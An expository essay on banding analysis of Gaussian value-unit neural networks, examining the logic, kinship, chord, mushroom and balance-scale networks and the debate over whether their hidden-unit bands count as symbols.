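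When the researchers put together the definite features of all the bands on the list, the result was very close to the textbook rule:

| Condition | Textbook rule | Network's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The connective is "if...then" | yes | yes |
| The first letter reappears in the second premise | yes | yes |
| It has the same sign there | yes | yes |
| The second letter reappears in the conclusion | yes | yes |
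| It has the same sign there | yes | no |

The network had only been shown arguments and corrected, never given this rule, so Berkeley is right to find the resemblance striking. In *PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations of classical theories*, Dawson, Medler and Berkeley (1997) argue from analyses of this kind that the inside of a network can have "a very classical appearance".

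But the network had to learn less than the resemblance suggests. In the training set, the first three conditions are enough to pick out the valid modus ponens arguments, and the last two then follow. If the first letter is in the second premise, the second letter is always in the conclusion. Any band whose arguments all have the first match will therefore also have the second match among its definite features, even if the unit does not respond to it. The fourth "yes" in the network's column might be part of how the network works, or a by-product of how Bechtel and Abrahamsen built the problems. One could find out by looking at the weights, or by giving the network an argument like "If A then B; A; therefore C".

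### The missing condition

The network's rule omits the condition that the second letter must have the same sign in the conclusion as in the first premise. Berkeley calls this difference minor and attributes it to the restricted training set, which never required the network to check that condition. This explanation is correct, because each "if...then" argument in the set either keeps the signs of both letters (modus ponens and its invalid counterpart) or reverses both (modus tollens and its counterpart). Once the network has compared the first letter's signs, comparing the second letter's signs adds no information.

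The difference is logically important, though. Without this condition, the rule accepts "If A then not C; A; therefore C", whose conclusion is the opposite of what follows from the premises.

The bands of unit 7 suggest why the network would make this mistake. Bechtel and Abrahamsen report that unit 7 was the only unit sensitive to the sign of the second letter, and with "if...then" it has the same activation for both signs. So the hidden units should respond to "If A then not C; A; therefore C" in almost the same way as to "If A then C; A; therefore C", which was in the training set as a valid modus ponens. The output units receive input only from the hidden units, so they should give the same answer to both. This is a firm prediction about an argument the network was never given, and it is possible only because somebody analysed the bands.

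The network also learned rules that are not in logic textbooks. One example in Bechtel and Abrahamsen is a default rule that treats an "or" argument as a valid alternative syllogism unless some other feature stands out. Half of the "or" arguments in the training set are invalid, so the rule only works if the network can flag the exceptions. Band B of unit 3 seems to do this for 12 invalid alternative syllogisms, which strongly activate the unit, while most arguments leave it nearly inactive. A default with exceptions works for these 576 arguments, but it is not a good rule of inference, because "A or B; C; therefore D" has none of the features that usually mark an argument as invalid and might well be classified as valid.

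### New arguments, new runs and the meaning of "almost all"

Berkeley does not report testing the network on new arguments. All 576 arguments were in the training set, so a test would have needed arguments outside the twelve forms. With three connectives and 12 other bits, the input units can represent 3 × 2¹², or 12,288, different arguments, and the training set contained fewer than 5% of them. In earlier tests, Bechtel and Abrahamsen held back some of the 576 arguments, but those followed the same forms as the rest, so a network without the fifth condition could have passed.

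This limits what we can conclude from the modus ponens rule. The rule accurately summarizes how the network grouped the training arguments, but the network might not apply it to other arguments. This would be easy to check for the cases above.

Berkeley's account also covers only one trained network. Training starts from random weights, so a second run might have divided the task among the hidden units differently, perhaps without any unit as tidy as unit 8. The rule could also change, because the training set requires a network to check the sign of one letter but does not determine which. Another network could check the second letter and ignore the first. Its rule for modus ponens would also match four of the five textbook conditions, but it would accept "If A then C; not A; therefore C". I expect most runs would produce bands for the connective, since it carries so much information about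 the answer, but the published accounts do not include the repeated runs needed to confirm this. Evidence from other tasks weakens that expectation. Piercey and Dawson write that value-unit networks rarely have bands that each stand for one specific component of a problem, as some bands do here.

The sources differ on how many of the bands could be interpreted. The abstract of the 1995 paper says "almost all", Berkeley's later account says "most", and neither gives a count. "Most" is the safer word on the available figures. Units 3, 7 and 8 have nine bands between them, eight of which have definite features, but Berkeley presumably chose these examples because they were instructive. Bechtel and Abrahamsen report that the bands of two of the ten units were uninterpretable. If those two units had about as many bands as the others, roughly a fifth of the network's bands had no interpretation,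 not counting the featureless bands near zero in other units.

Counting bands also hides how much they differ in size. Only one of unit 3's three bands has no definite features, but it contains 456 of the 576 arguments (79%). For those arguments, the analysis of unit 3 shows only that they fall outside the other two bands.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen suggest that the uninterpretable bands may have helped the network in ways too subtle to express in a few simple rules. The bands may equally have done nothing. Setting the two units to zero and counting the errors, as Medler and colleagues later did with another network, would show whether the network needed those units.

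## Why Gaussian units produce bands

The published explanation of banding is geometric. The patterns that fully activate a value unit lie in one hyperplane, and the patterns in any parallel hyperplane share the same net input and therefore the same activation. Dawson therefore expects activations to fall into groups, one for each of these sets of patterns. McCaughan and colleagues described this geometry in 1999 and used it to distinguish value units from sigmoid units.

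The point about hyperplanes isn't enough by itself, because it also applies to sigmoid units, which compute the same weighted sum. Nor does it explain the gaps, since the hyperplanes may lie so close together that the plot is a smear. A fuller explanation takes three steps:

1. The inputs are bits, so a hidden unit can receive only a limited number of net inputs, and only a few if most of its weights are near zero or cancel out.
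2. The bell curve turns every net input far from μ, on either side, into an activation near zero.
3. A high activation therefore means that net input almost exactly equals μ, which ties the input bits to one another.

The second step comes from Dawson's description of the value unit. The first and third steps are inferences from the formulas, and so are the calculations below that have no cited source.

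### How few net inputs a unit can have

A unit with k non-zero weights from binary inputs can have at most 2ᵏ different net inputs. With 14 such weights, the maximum is 16,384, enough for each of the 576 logic arguments to have a different net input. If only two weights are non-zero, the maximum is four. Equal weights reduce the number further, whatever the activation function.

A trained network shows how far this can go. Dawson trained value units to sort 48 chords into four types, with one input bit for each of the twelve notes in an octave. In one hidden unit the twelve weights have only two values. Six notes spaced two semitones apart (C, D, E, F♯, G♯ and A♯) have a weight of −0.77, and the other six have a weight of 0.75. All that matters to this unit is how many notes a chord takes from each group, so the 48 chords produce just five net inputs:

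| Chords | Notes at 0.75 | Notes at −0.77 | Net input | Value unit (μ = −0.03) | Sigmoid unit (θ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dominant sevenths | 3 | 1 | 1.48 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| 6 major triads | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| 12 major sevenths, 12 sixths | 2 | 2 | −0.04 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 6 major triads | 1 | 2 | −0.79 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 6 dominant sevenths | 1 | 3 | −1.56 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

The value-unit activations calculated from the weights match the ones Dawson recorded. The last column shows what a sigmoid unit would output if the logistic function were applied to the same net inputs. These outputs form five bands, so repeated weights can produce bands in either kind of unit. The value unit has only three bands, which are easier to name: dominant sevenths, major triads, and the rest. Four of the sigmoid unit's five bands depend on the chord's root note, which is irrelevant to the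 task.

Unequal weights can produce more bands. One hidden unit in the kinship network has six bands, each containing all 52 questions about one family. Three input bits code the family, so three weights are enough to produce the six bands if the other 18 bits have no effect. Suppose those weights are −0.55, 0.2 and 0.35, and the net input would be 0.6 above μ with all three bits off. Families 3, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 4 then produce activations of 0.02, 0.06, 0.13, 0.60, 0.82 and 0.99. These weights are invented, but they put the families in the same order as the bands Piercey and Dawson list for this unit.

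### What the bell curve adds

The bell curve is so steep that two net inputs differing by 0.1 can produce activations 0.15 apart on a value unit's density plot, but at most 0.025 apart on a sigmoid unit's. A sigmoid network could produce the same separation with weights six times as large.

The bell curve also compresses differences at both ends of the plot. Net inputs within 0.1 of μ produce activations of about 0.97 or more, and those far from μ on either side fall in the near-zero band. Sigmoid units compress the ends too, but they keep very low and very high net inputs apart.

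The Gaussian curve can't produce gaps from a smooth spread of net inputs. If net inputs were spread evenly from μ − 3 to μ + 3, about 60% of the patterns would have activations below 0.01 and 6% would have activations above 0.9. The remaining 34% would be spread continuously between those values. Separate bands in the middle of a plot require net inputs that are already grouped.

### Why a strong response means an equality

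If a value unit's activation is 0.9 or more, its net input must be within 0.18 of μ, whereas a sigmoid unit's net input could be any amount above its threshold from 2.2 up. When a value unit is at its peak, changing any bit with a sizeable weight lowers its activation unless another bit changes to compensate.

Definite features arise because the net input must equal μ at the unit's peak. Suppose only two bits, a and b, affect the unit. If their weights are w and −w and μ is 0, then w(a − b) = 0 at the peak, so the bits must be equal. If both weights and μ are w, then a + b = 1, so the bits must be opposite, as in exclusive-or. Both are binary definite features. If only one bit affects the unit and μ is 0, that bit must be off at the peak, which is a unary definite feature.

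The two-bit letter codes in the logic problems allow a more useful version. Give a value unit weights of 2 and 1 from the bits of one letter, weights of −2 and −1 from the bits of another, and a μ of 0. The first two weights turn D, A, B and C into 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the other two subtract the second letter's number. Net input is therefore zero only when the letters match. The 16 possible pairs form three bands:

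| Pairs of letters | Net input | Activation | Definite features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 matching pairs | 0 | 1.00 | First bits equal, second bits equal |
| 6 pairs such as A and B | 1 or −1 | 0.04 | Second bits opposite |
| 6 pairs such as A and C | 2, −2, 3 or −3 | 0.00 | First bits opposite |

The features of the top band amount to "same letter", a relation that matters in logic, while those of the other two bands are by-products of how the letters are coded. The sizes of the weights also matter. With weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1, the unit would not distinguish A (01) from B (10), because the bits of each add up to 1.

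A single sigmoid unit cannot turn on for matching letters and stay off for all other pairs. For any code and any weights, each letter in each position makes a fixed contribution to net input, so the net inputs for AA and BB add up to the same total as those for AB and BA. If AA and BB are both above a threshold, at least one of AB and BA must be above it too.

A sigmoid unit can also have a band made up of matching pairs. With the same four weights and θ at 0, every matching pair produces an activation of 0.5, and the nearest other pairs are at 0.27 and 0.73. A density plot would show that band, with the same definite features as the Gaussian unit's band. But a sigmoid output unit can't single out the middle band of one hidden unit, because its response to that unit's activation only rises or only falls. The network would have to combine several hidden units to detect a match, so training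 is less likely to arrive at these weights. The two kinds of unit probably differ mainly in which weights training tends to find.

Value units in the output layer may also encourage banding. Such a unit turns on only when its net input is very close to its μ, so all the patterns that should turn it on must produce nearly the same weighted sum of hidden activations. The simplest way to achieve this is for many of them to produce the same hidden activations. The extra term in the 1992 learning rule strengthens this effect by pulling the output unit's net input toward μ. A sigmoid output unit turns on whenever its net input is high enough, so the hidden activations can vary more. If this is right, a network with value units in its hidden layer and sigmoid units in its output layer should have blurrier bands.

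A unit with weights of 1, 1 and −1 and a μ of 0 responds fully when a + b = c. This happens when all three bits are off, when only a and c are on, and when only b and c are on. No bit is constant across these three patterns, and no two bits are always equal or always opposite, so banding analysis would find no definite features in this band even though it follows an exact rule. Some of the kinship bands whose descriptions contain an "or" may be of this kind.

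### Working back to the weights of unit 8

Berkeley gives the mean activations of the connective detector's three bands but not its weights. An activation of y means the net input is √(−ln y / π) from μ, so the mean activations correspond to distances of about 1.06 for "or", 0.84 for "if...then" and 0.25 for "not both".

These distances don't show which side of μ each net input is on, so more than one set of weights fits them. The two sets below are illustrations, and the real weights may be different. The "offset" is the average contribution of the other twelve bits minus μ, and the lower rows give net input minus μ.

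| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from first connective bit | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Weight from second connective bit | 0.59 | 1.09 |
| Offset | 0.47 | −0.03 |
| "Or" (01) | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| "If...then" (11) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| "Not both" (10) | 0.25 | −0.25 |

In the first set, all three connectives are on the same side of μ, and the unit would work much like a reversed steep sigmoid unit. In the second, "not both" is on the opposite side from the other two. In two further sets, "or" and "if...then" are on opposite sides. Each of the four sets has a mirror image with every sign reversed.

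A researcher could narrow down these four sets by giving the network arguments with the connective code 00, which no training argument has. Net input would then differ from μ only by the offset, so the activation would be about 0.50 with the first set, 1.00 with the second and almost 0 with the other two.

The separation between bands also limits the effect of the other twelve bits, which encode letters and negations. The net inputs for "or" and "if...then" are only 0.22 apart, so these bits can together vary the net input by no more than about 0.22 without closing the gap. Either their weights average less than about 0.02 in size, or their effects largely cancel out on the training arguments.

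### Bands that merge unlike patterns

Because the bell curve is symmetric, a band can combine patterns from both sides of μ, and the two groups may have little in common. This is the main objection to reading bands as features.

In the chord network, for example, the notes of a C major triad add up to −0.79 and those of a C♯ major triad to 0.73. Both sums are 0.76 from μ, so both chords fall in the band at 0.16. Merging them helps because the task is to identify a chord's type regardless of its root.

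Other mergers combine groups that the network must then separate. The long description of one mushroom band, for example, seems to combine two descriptions. Its bruised mushrooms smell of almond or anise and are edible, while its unbruised ones smell foul or musty and are poisonous. Dawson and Medler found that the network needed a second hidden unit to pick out the edible ones. Because they had fixed μ at 0 for every unit, the two groups might have net inputs of opposite sign, or they might have the same net input. The net-input plot in Gunay's software would show which.

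Two patterns in the same band may be there for different reasons, although the usual analysis assumes they share one. The remedy is to split each band by the side of μ on which its patterns' net inputs fall, and then list the features of each group.

Mergers don't generally seem to make networks unreadable. In *On the properties of periodic perceptrons*, McCaughan (1997) studied units with a periodic activation function, which rises and falls repeatedly as net input grows. A series of different net inputs can each produce a strong response from such a unit, so we would expect even more mergers than in a value unit. McCaughan still found the internal structure interpretable and could extract rules from it. This also suggests that the Gaussian's particular shape is not essential.

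### Whether tidy data would be enough

The training sets may partly explain the bands. The logic and kinship problems use a few bits and a few rules, so perhaps almost any unit would show bands on them, and the first step of the Gaussian explanation depends on binary inputs. But Dawson and Medler report that the 1995 team did not find banding to be typical of networks with logistic units.

The connective detector is hard to explain by tidy data alone. A single bit guarantees a gap only if its weight is larger than the range the less heavily weighted bits can cover, and both connective bits in unit 8 seem to meet this condition. If the 14 weights were random, spread evenly over a range centred on zero, and every combination of the other twelve bits occurred, two weights would each outweigh the remaining twelve combined in about one unit in 479 million. The training set contains only some of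 the combinations, but even if this halved the range of the twelve bits, the figure would be one in 117,000. Training therefore almost certainly produced these bands, although the coding of the problems made them possible.

The value of an untrained network as a control depends heavily on the size of its starting weights. Piercey and Dawson chose starting weights and biases between −0.1 and 0.1, and a kinship question turns on at most seven input bits. Net input would typically start about 0.15 from μ, giving an activation of about 0.93, so the points in an untrained plot would form a single cluster near the right-hand edge. That would prove little, because weights this small could hardly produce anything else. Dawson and Medler's starting weights for the mushroom network ranged from −1 to 1, so the points in its untrained plots should be much more spread out.

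A fairer control would shuffle each hidden unit's trained weights among its inputs, keeping their sizes but breaking their connection to particular bits. If tidy data causes the bands, the shuffled network should have about as many bands, with about as many definite features. If training causes the bands by matching weights to the problem, most should blur, and any that remain should have features that don't help with the task. A unit with two large weights might still have clear bands after shuffling, but they would probably separate arguments by something like the sign of one letter rather than by the connective.

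Continuous inputs would test the other half of the explanation. The quickest test is to add random noise to the input bits of a trained network. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.09 on each bit should close the gap between "or" and "if...then" with the first set of weights for unit 8, and about 0.05 should be enough with the second. A stronger test would be to train a new network on inputs that vary continuously. Only the clusters near 0 and 1 should remain if bands depend entirely on binary inputs, but some bands should appear in between if the output units also push hidden activations together.

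Nobody seems to have published either control for a banded network. In the closest work, Mike Carbonaro compared the hidden units of two networks on a concept-learning task, in what he calls their dynamic and final states. One network had extra output units to help it learn faster and generalize better. Because this compared two ways of training a network, it doesn't show how much banding there would be without training.

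## Whether bands are symbols

Some of the logic network's bands match ideas from a logic textbook, such as "or" and "if...then". In 1997 Berkeley used these bands to argue that networks might be symbolic systems, although many connectionists had presented networks as an alternative to symbols. Piercey and Dawson, who studied the same kind of network, disagreed. The dispute is partly about what "symbol" means and partly about how a network's output units use the bands.

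### Symbols and subsymbols

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, distinguished two ways of modelling the mind. Traditional models are computer programs that manipulate symbols according to rules, and each symbol refers to something. The corresponding items in a network are subsymbols, which Smolensky defined as the activities of individual units. It usually takes many subsymbols to represent what one symbol represents. The network only does arithmetic with them, so a single step in a program, such as fetching an item from memory, may correspond to many small numerical operations.

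Smolensky also expected subsymbols to represent finer details than the concepts people consciously use to think about a task. He therefore recommended analysing networks at a higher level as well, where groups of subsymbols amount to symbols. At that level, a network's behaviour can follow strict rules even though no part of the network applies a rule. The logic network's rule for modus ponens fits this description, since it appears only in the combined bands of ten units.

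Unit 8, the connective detector, fits only part of Smolensky's account. Its activity is a subsymbol because it is the activity of a single unit. But unit 8 represents nothing finer than "or", a concept that every logic student uses consciously. Berkeley relies on the single-unit definition. For Piercey and Dawson, a network is subsymbolic only if its individual hidden units do not represent features that a single symbol could represent. On their reading, unit 8 is an exception to the subsymbolic pattern.

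The meaning of "symbol" was just as unsettled. Vera and Simon, who defended the traditional approach, proposed a broad definition in 1993: "We call patterns symbols when they can designate or denote." They counted ALVINN, a network that steered a vehicle from camera images, as a symbol system. Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994), in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, objected that this definition was far too broad. They agreed that ALVINN's hidden units represent things, but they also required symbols to combine with one another, and they described the hidden units as "tuned filters".

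Symbols can combine as words do in a sentence. "Mary" is a part of "John loves Mary", and the same word can change places to make "Mary loves John", which means something different. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), treated this kind of structure as the main difference between traditional models and networks. They pointed out that having a handle may be one of the features that make up a network's representation of a cup, but it is not a part of that representation in the way "Mary" is a part of the sentence.

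Bands combine only in a weaker sense than symbols do. The kinship network's six hidden units, with 6, 7, 5, 7, 4 and 9 bands, allow 52,920 different lists of bands. But a band of one unit cannot replace a band of another, appear twice in a list or contain another band, so the list is more like a completed form than a sentence. In the logic network, the list for modus ponens does not record which letters the argument uses, so the hidden units have no symbol for A that could move from a premise to a conclusion. The network does not need one because it only classifies arguments. A network that had to write the conclusion would need to keep track of the letters.

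### Berkeley's argument

Berkeley first gave his argument as a talk in 1997 and published it in 2000. It has four steps:

1. The activity of a single hidden unit is a subsymbol, so each dot in a density plot is a subsymbol.
2. Each dot in unit 8's plot denotes a connective.
3. According to Vera and Simon, a pattern that denotes something is a symbol.
4. The dots in unit 8's plot are therefore both subsymbols and symbols.

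Berkeley concluded that if the broad definition is right, symbols and subsymbols may differ less than people had supposed, and the logic network is suggestive evidence that networks are symbolic systems. If Touretzky and Pomerleau are right, the dots are representations but not symbols. Berkeley did not choose between the definitions in the talk. He returned to the word "symbol" in a later paper, *What the &lt;0.70, 1.17, 0.99, 1.07&gt; is a Symbol?* (2008). His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a talk with nearly the same title in April 1998, less than a year after the first talk.

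The argument depends mostly on the third step. The input units of the logic network denote letters and connectives because Bechtel and Abrahamsen designed the code that way. On the broad definition, their activities are symbols even before training, as are the coded inputs of almost any other network. With banding, a hidden unit can also come to denote something, although nobody assigned it a meaning.

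The argument's second step also holds for fewer dots than the conclusion needs. Most of unit 3's dots are in its featureless band, and it is hard to name anything they denote. The argument therefore supports the claim that some subsymbols are symbols on a broad definition. The claim that networks in general are symbolic systems would need much more support.

Whether to call unit 8's activations symbols is a question about words. Both sides accept the same plots and the same definite features, and choosing one definition over the other doesn't change the predicted response to any argument. Piercey and Dawson's reply was mostly about the mechanism by which the output units turn bands into answers.

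### The kinship network

Piercey and Dawson argued that bands with a simple meaning of their own, like those of unit 8, are rare in value-unit networks. Their example was the kinship network. They adapted its task from one that Geoffrey Hinton published in 1986, which had 104 questions about two families. Their version had six families, with 52 questions about each. The network had 6 hidden value units and 9 output value units.

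In one of the families, Christopher and Penelope are the parents of Arthur and Victoria, while Andrew and Christine are the parents of James and Jennifer. Victoria and James have two children, Colin and Charlotte. Arthur's wife is Margaret, and Jennifer's husband is Charles. The other five families have different names in the same positions.

Nine bits identify a person, both in the question and in the answer:

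| Bits | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Family | 001 to 110 |
| 4 | Sex | 1 for male, 0 for female |
| 5–6 | Generation | 01, 10 or 11, from oldest to youngest |
| 7–9 | Position within the generation | 001, 010 or 100 |

Husbands and wives share a position. For example, Christopher and Penelope are both 001 in the first generation, and Victoria and James are both 010 in the second. Colin has two aunts, Margaret (001) and Jennifer (100), so the network outputs both by turning on two position bits.

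Piercey and Dawson number the hidden units 0 to 5. Units 0 and 4 respond only to the family. Unit 0 has a separate band for each of the six families, while unit 4 has separate bands for families 1, 5 and 6 and one band for the other three. The remaining four units respond to positions and relationships within the tree, regardless of family. Most of their bands contain a large or mixed group of questions, and none of these groups consists of the questions about a single person.

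### "Who is Victoria's father?"

Piercey and Dawson explain the network's answers by coarse coding, in which the overlap of several broadly tuned units represents one precise item. Neuroscientists explain in the same way why perception can be more accurate than any of the individual cells it depends on. To show how this works, Piercey and Dawson follow the question "Who is Victoria's father?" through the four units that ignore the family:

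| Hidden unit | Band | Questions in the band | What the questions ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 156 | Anyone except an aunt or uncle |
| 2 | B | 12 | Victoria's father or mother |
| 3 | D | 36 | A parent of Victoria or James, or the spouse of Andrew or Christine |
| 5 | A | 156 | A male relative |

The counts cover all six families, so "Victoria" here also means the women in her position in the other five. Only Christopher's position in the tree satisfies all four descriptions.

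If the question is about Victoria's mother instead, the bands of units 1, 2 and 3 stay the same and unit 5 changes from band A to band H. The correct answer also changes by only one bit, because the codes for Christopher and Penelope differ only in the bit for sex. Piercey and Dawson conclude that the bands act as subsymbols, since it takes several bands together to identify a person.

For this question, however, only two of the four bands, those of units 2 and 5, narrow the choice. Unit 2's band contains just 12 questions, two from each family, and all of them also fall in the bands given for units 1 and 3. Unit 5's band excludes the six about mothers, and units 0 and 4 identify the family. Unit 3 matters more for other questions. "Who is Christopher's son?" (Arthur) and "Who are Colin's uncles?" (Arthur and Charles) fall in the same bands of units 1, 2 and 5, so only unit 3 distinguishes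 them.

### Reading the bands from the answers

Piercey and Dawson describe every band by what its questions have in common, because definite features are properties of the input bits. The output units have to produce the code for the answer, and some of the bands look much simpler if we group the questions by their answers. Unit 2 is the clearest case:

| Band of unit 2 | Questions | In each family | Answer |
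|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | The 40 other questions | Someone in the second or third generation |
| B | 12 | Victoria's father and mother | Christopher or Penelope |
| C | 24 | Arthur's father and mother, Christopher's wife, Penelope's husband | Christopher or Penelope |
| D | 12 | Jennifer's father and mother | Andrew or Christine |
| E | 24 | James's father and mother, Andrew's wife, Christine's husband | Andrew or Christine |

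Piercey and Dawson list band A as having no definite features. But it contains exactly the questions whose answers are outside the first generation. In the answer code, the first of the two generation bits is 1 for every question in band A and 0 for those in the other four bands.

Two more units follow the same pattern. All the questions in unit 5's band A have male answers, and all those in its other bands have female answers, so band A determines the sex bit. Unit 1's band A seems to determine the second generation bit, which is 1 for the first and third generations and 0 for the second. There are 156 questions with answers in the first or third generation, and band A contains 156 questions. This case is slightly less certain, because the published descriptions of two other bands in unit 1 cover more questions than those bands contain. If band A does determine this bit, that would explain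 why the description "neither aunt nor uncle" fitted so many questions outside the band. The description is true of the questions in band A but doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

The bell curve suggests how the output units could use these bands. Band A is probably the near-zero band in each of the three units, as it is in unit 4. Suppose that the output unit for sex is at its peak when unit 5 has near-zero activation. The answer "male" then requires no signal from unit 5, and any sufficiently strong signal moves the output unit off its peak and changes the answer to "female". The outgoing weights would confirm or refute this, but Piercey and Dawson do not include them.

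If the network works this way, no part of it finds the overlap of four bands. Each output unit sums the signals from the hidden units to set one bit, and nine separate sums produce Christopher's code. This supports Piercey and Dawson's view that the processing is numerical. But it weakens their claim that most bands lack a simple meaning, because several mixed groups of questions have simple answers in common. Including the correct output bits in the search for definite features would have revealed these shared answers automatically.

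### What a band means to the output units

Dawson and Piercey returned to the dispute in 2001 with two networks, one of them the logic network. They objected to Berkeley that the meaning of a single band is often hard to relate to the network's response until one considers it alongside the bands of other units. They also argued that what a band denotes to a researcher can be quite different from what it denotes to the output units.

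Unit 0 of the kinship network supports both objections. Its six bands tell a researcher exactly which family a question is about, so unit 4 looks redundant. But the output units could not produce the family code from unit 0 alone. The columns below follow the order of unit 0's bands, from A to F:

| Output bit | Family 3 | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 5 | Family 6 | Family 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
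| First | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If only unit 0 varies, an output value unit can be on over just one continuous range of unit 0's activation. Assuming that the letters run from the lowest activation to the highest, the second bit would have to be on in three separate ranges and the third bit in two, which no choice of weights can achieve. With unit 4 as well, each family becomes a point on a plane, and an output unit can select the right families with a strip of that plane. Piercey and Dawson compare the two units to a bottleneck that compresses three input bits into two activations, which the output units expand back into three bits.

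A similar doubt applies to the connective detector. A researcher can see three connectives in its plot, but two of the bands are so close together that the output units may receive little more than "not both" or "something else". Whether this matters to Berkeley's argument depends on whether a symbol must be readable by the rest of the network or only by a researcher, and Vera and Simon's definition doesn't specify which.

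### Removing a unit

One way to find out what a band does for the output units is to set its hidden unit to zero and count the errors. Piercey and Dawson did not report doing this in 1999, but they argued that without unit 0 the network would get the family wrong in a question about family 5, even though unit 4 has a band for family 5 and nothing else. This is plausible because the output units learned their weights with both signals present.

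Dawson and Piercey's 2001 paper included experiments in which they removed units, and they counted the results as evidence against Berkeley. In his 2006 reply, *Moving the Goal Posts*, Berkeley repeated the experiments and found that the effects depended on the threshold Dawson and Piercey had used to score the outputs. The significant effects disappeared when he used a threshold much closer to the one in the original studies.

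The threshold matters because removing a hidden unit can leave an output unit at an intermediate activation. An output of 0.6 counts as "on" if the cut-off is 0.5, but as neither "on" nor "off" under the limits of 0.9 and 0.1 that Piercey and Dawson used in training. The choice of threshold can therefore greatly change the number of errors counted for the same network.

Medler and colleagues also removed units from a logic network, one with nine hidden value units, and counted errors among the 192 arguments with each connective. Three of the units show how far a researcher's reading can predict the damage:

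| Unit removed | Connectives the unit was sensitive to | "Or" errors | "Not both" errors | "If...then" errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H6 | "Not both" | 0 | 192 | 0 |
| H5 | "If...then" and "not both" | 0 | 0 | 192 |
| H8 | None found | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings of H6 and H8 exactly predict the errors caused by removing those units. The reading of H5 is only partly right, because the unit is sensitive to "not both" but removing it causes no errors on those arguments. Medler and colleagues counted every output as either on or off, so a stricter rule could produce some errors where the count is now zero, but it would not remove any of the error counts of 192.

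The output code may explain the result for H5. In Bechtel and Abrahamsen's code, the two output units that give the type of argument are both off for "not both", and at least one is on for every other type. Without the signal from H5, an output unit that should be on can easily move off its narrow peak, but one that should be off may stay off. A hidden unit can therefore carry information about a connective without being necessary for the answer.

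Removing a unit by setting its activation to zero can also miss information carried by its near-zero band, because activations in that band barely change. In the kinship network, removing unit 5 should leave nearly all the male answers intact. If the output unit for sex depends mainly on unit 5, the female answers should become male, and the network would answer "Who is Victoria's mother?" with "Christopher". Setting unit 5 to its average activation would show whether the male answers depend on its near-zero activation.

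### Whether the network merely implements a classical theory

Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued that a network without symbols that combine cannot explain thought, and that a network with them may only implement a traditional theory, as a computer chip implements a program. The psychological theory would then be in the program, and the network would add only details about the hardware.

*PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations*, by Dawson, Medler and Berkeley, argues that even if the inside of a network looks classical, its interpretation can still be a cognitive theory that nobody can dismiss as a mere implementation. Dawson's later reply to Berkeley is consistent with this. A network can look classical in what its bands represent and still process those representations differently.

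The logic network provides some support for the claim. Its rule for modus ponens omits one of the textbook's conditions, and the network seems to treat "or" arguments as valid unless something marks them as exceptions. A program that implemented the textbook rules would do neither. Nobody had specified the network's rules in advance, so the analysis produced a new account of how a system could solve these problems.

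But a traditional program could also check four conditions and use a default with exceptions. The differences show that the network does not implement the textbook's rules, but it may implement others. Inputs between the usual values would be a better test. If the connective bits changed gradually from "or" to "if...then", a program with strict rules would switch at a definite point, while the network's outputs should change continuously and might pass through answers that belong to neither connective. Smolensky's view predicts such departures from strict rules, which it treats as only an approximate description of what a network does.

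To support the network as a model of human reasoning, researchers would have to compare its errors with those of students on the same arguments, including arguments outside the original twelve forms. Students make many mistakes in logic, but probably few would accept "If A then not C; A; therefore C", which is valid under the network's rule.

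## Later value-unit networks, from mushrooms to music

Logic and kinship problems have exact rules and short codes, so they suit a method that looks for constant bits. Dawson and his students also trained value-unit networks to classify mushrooms, predict which way a balance scale will tip, and name chords. They could usually explain how a network worked, but they came to rely less on the bands of single units and more on weights and on clusters of patterns.

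### Mushrooms and the reasons for an answer

In 2000 Dawson's group reused the 8,124 mushrooms from Dawson and Medler's 1996 work to test whether they could put a known theory into a network and then find it there. They first used standard machine-learning techniques to build a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or a verdict. The tree classified the mushrooms as edible or poisonous from 21 features, such as odour.

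The group then trained a network with extra output units. One part of the output indicated whether the mushroom was edible, and the extra units gave the reason for that answer according to the tree. The researchers analysed the trained network and found that its internal structure matched the tree perfectly. They also trained a second network on the same mushrooms without the extra outputs, and it solved the problem by a different method.

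Both networks used value units and both were interpretable, so the mushroom data do not dictate one solution.

The extra outputs also make the perfect match less surprising. A network can't output different reasons for two mushrooms unless its hidden activations differ, so training forced the hidden units to separate the branches of the tree. The hidden units could still have separated them in a way that nobody could interpret.

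### A balance scale without bands

Jean Piaget used a balance scale to study how children's reasoning develops. In a later version of the task, identical blocks hang from pegs on both sides of the scale, and the child predicts which side will go down. The correct method is to multiply the number of blocks on each side by their distance from the centre. The side with the larger product, or torque, goes down.

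In *A Network Interpretation Approach to the Balance Scale Task*, Zimmerman (1999) trained a network on a balance scale with five pegs on each side and one to five blocks on one peg per side, which gives 5⁴ = 625 problems. For each side, five input units represent the blocks and five represent the pegs. Three blocks on the third peg turn on the first three block units and only the third peg unit. The network had four hidden value units and two output value units, one for each side, which both stay off if the scale balances. It solved all 625 problems after 4,120 passes.

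The density plots had no clear bands. In one hidden unit, activations were low for problems that tip right, high for problems that tip left, and in between for balanced problems, but the dots ran together. Zimmerman therefore looked at the weights. The weights from the left side were close to mirror images of those from the right, so equal loads at equal distances cancelled out.

Dawson and Zimmerman reasoned that a hidden unit could not be computing torque, because it adds its inputs and cannot multiply them. They proposed that it instead adds the number of blocks to the peg number on each side and compares the two sums. In three of the four hidden units, net input had a correlation of 0.97 with this additive rule (ignoring sign) and 0.92 with the difference in torque.

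But the additive rule does not solve every problem. Dawson and Zimmerman's paper states that it does, while Zimmerman's thesis counts 573 correct answers out of 625. The rule fails, for example, when one block on the fifth peg is set against three blocks on the third peg, because both sides add up to 6 but their torques are 5 and 9. The network also got the other 52 problems right, so it must have used something more exact.

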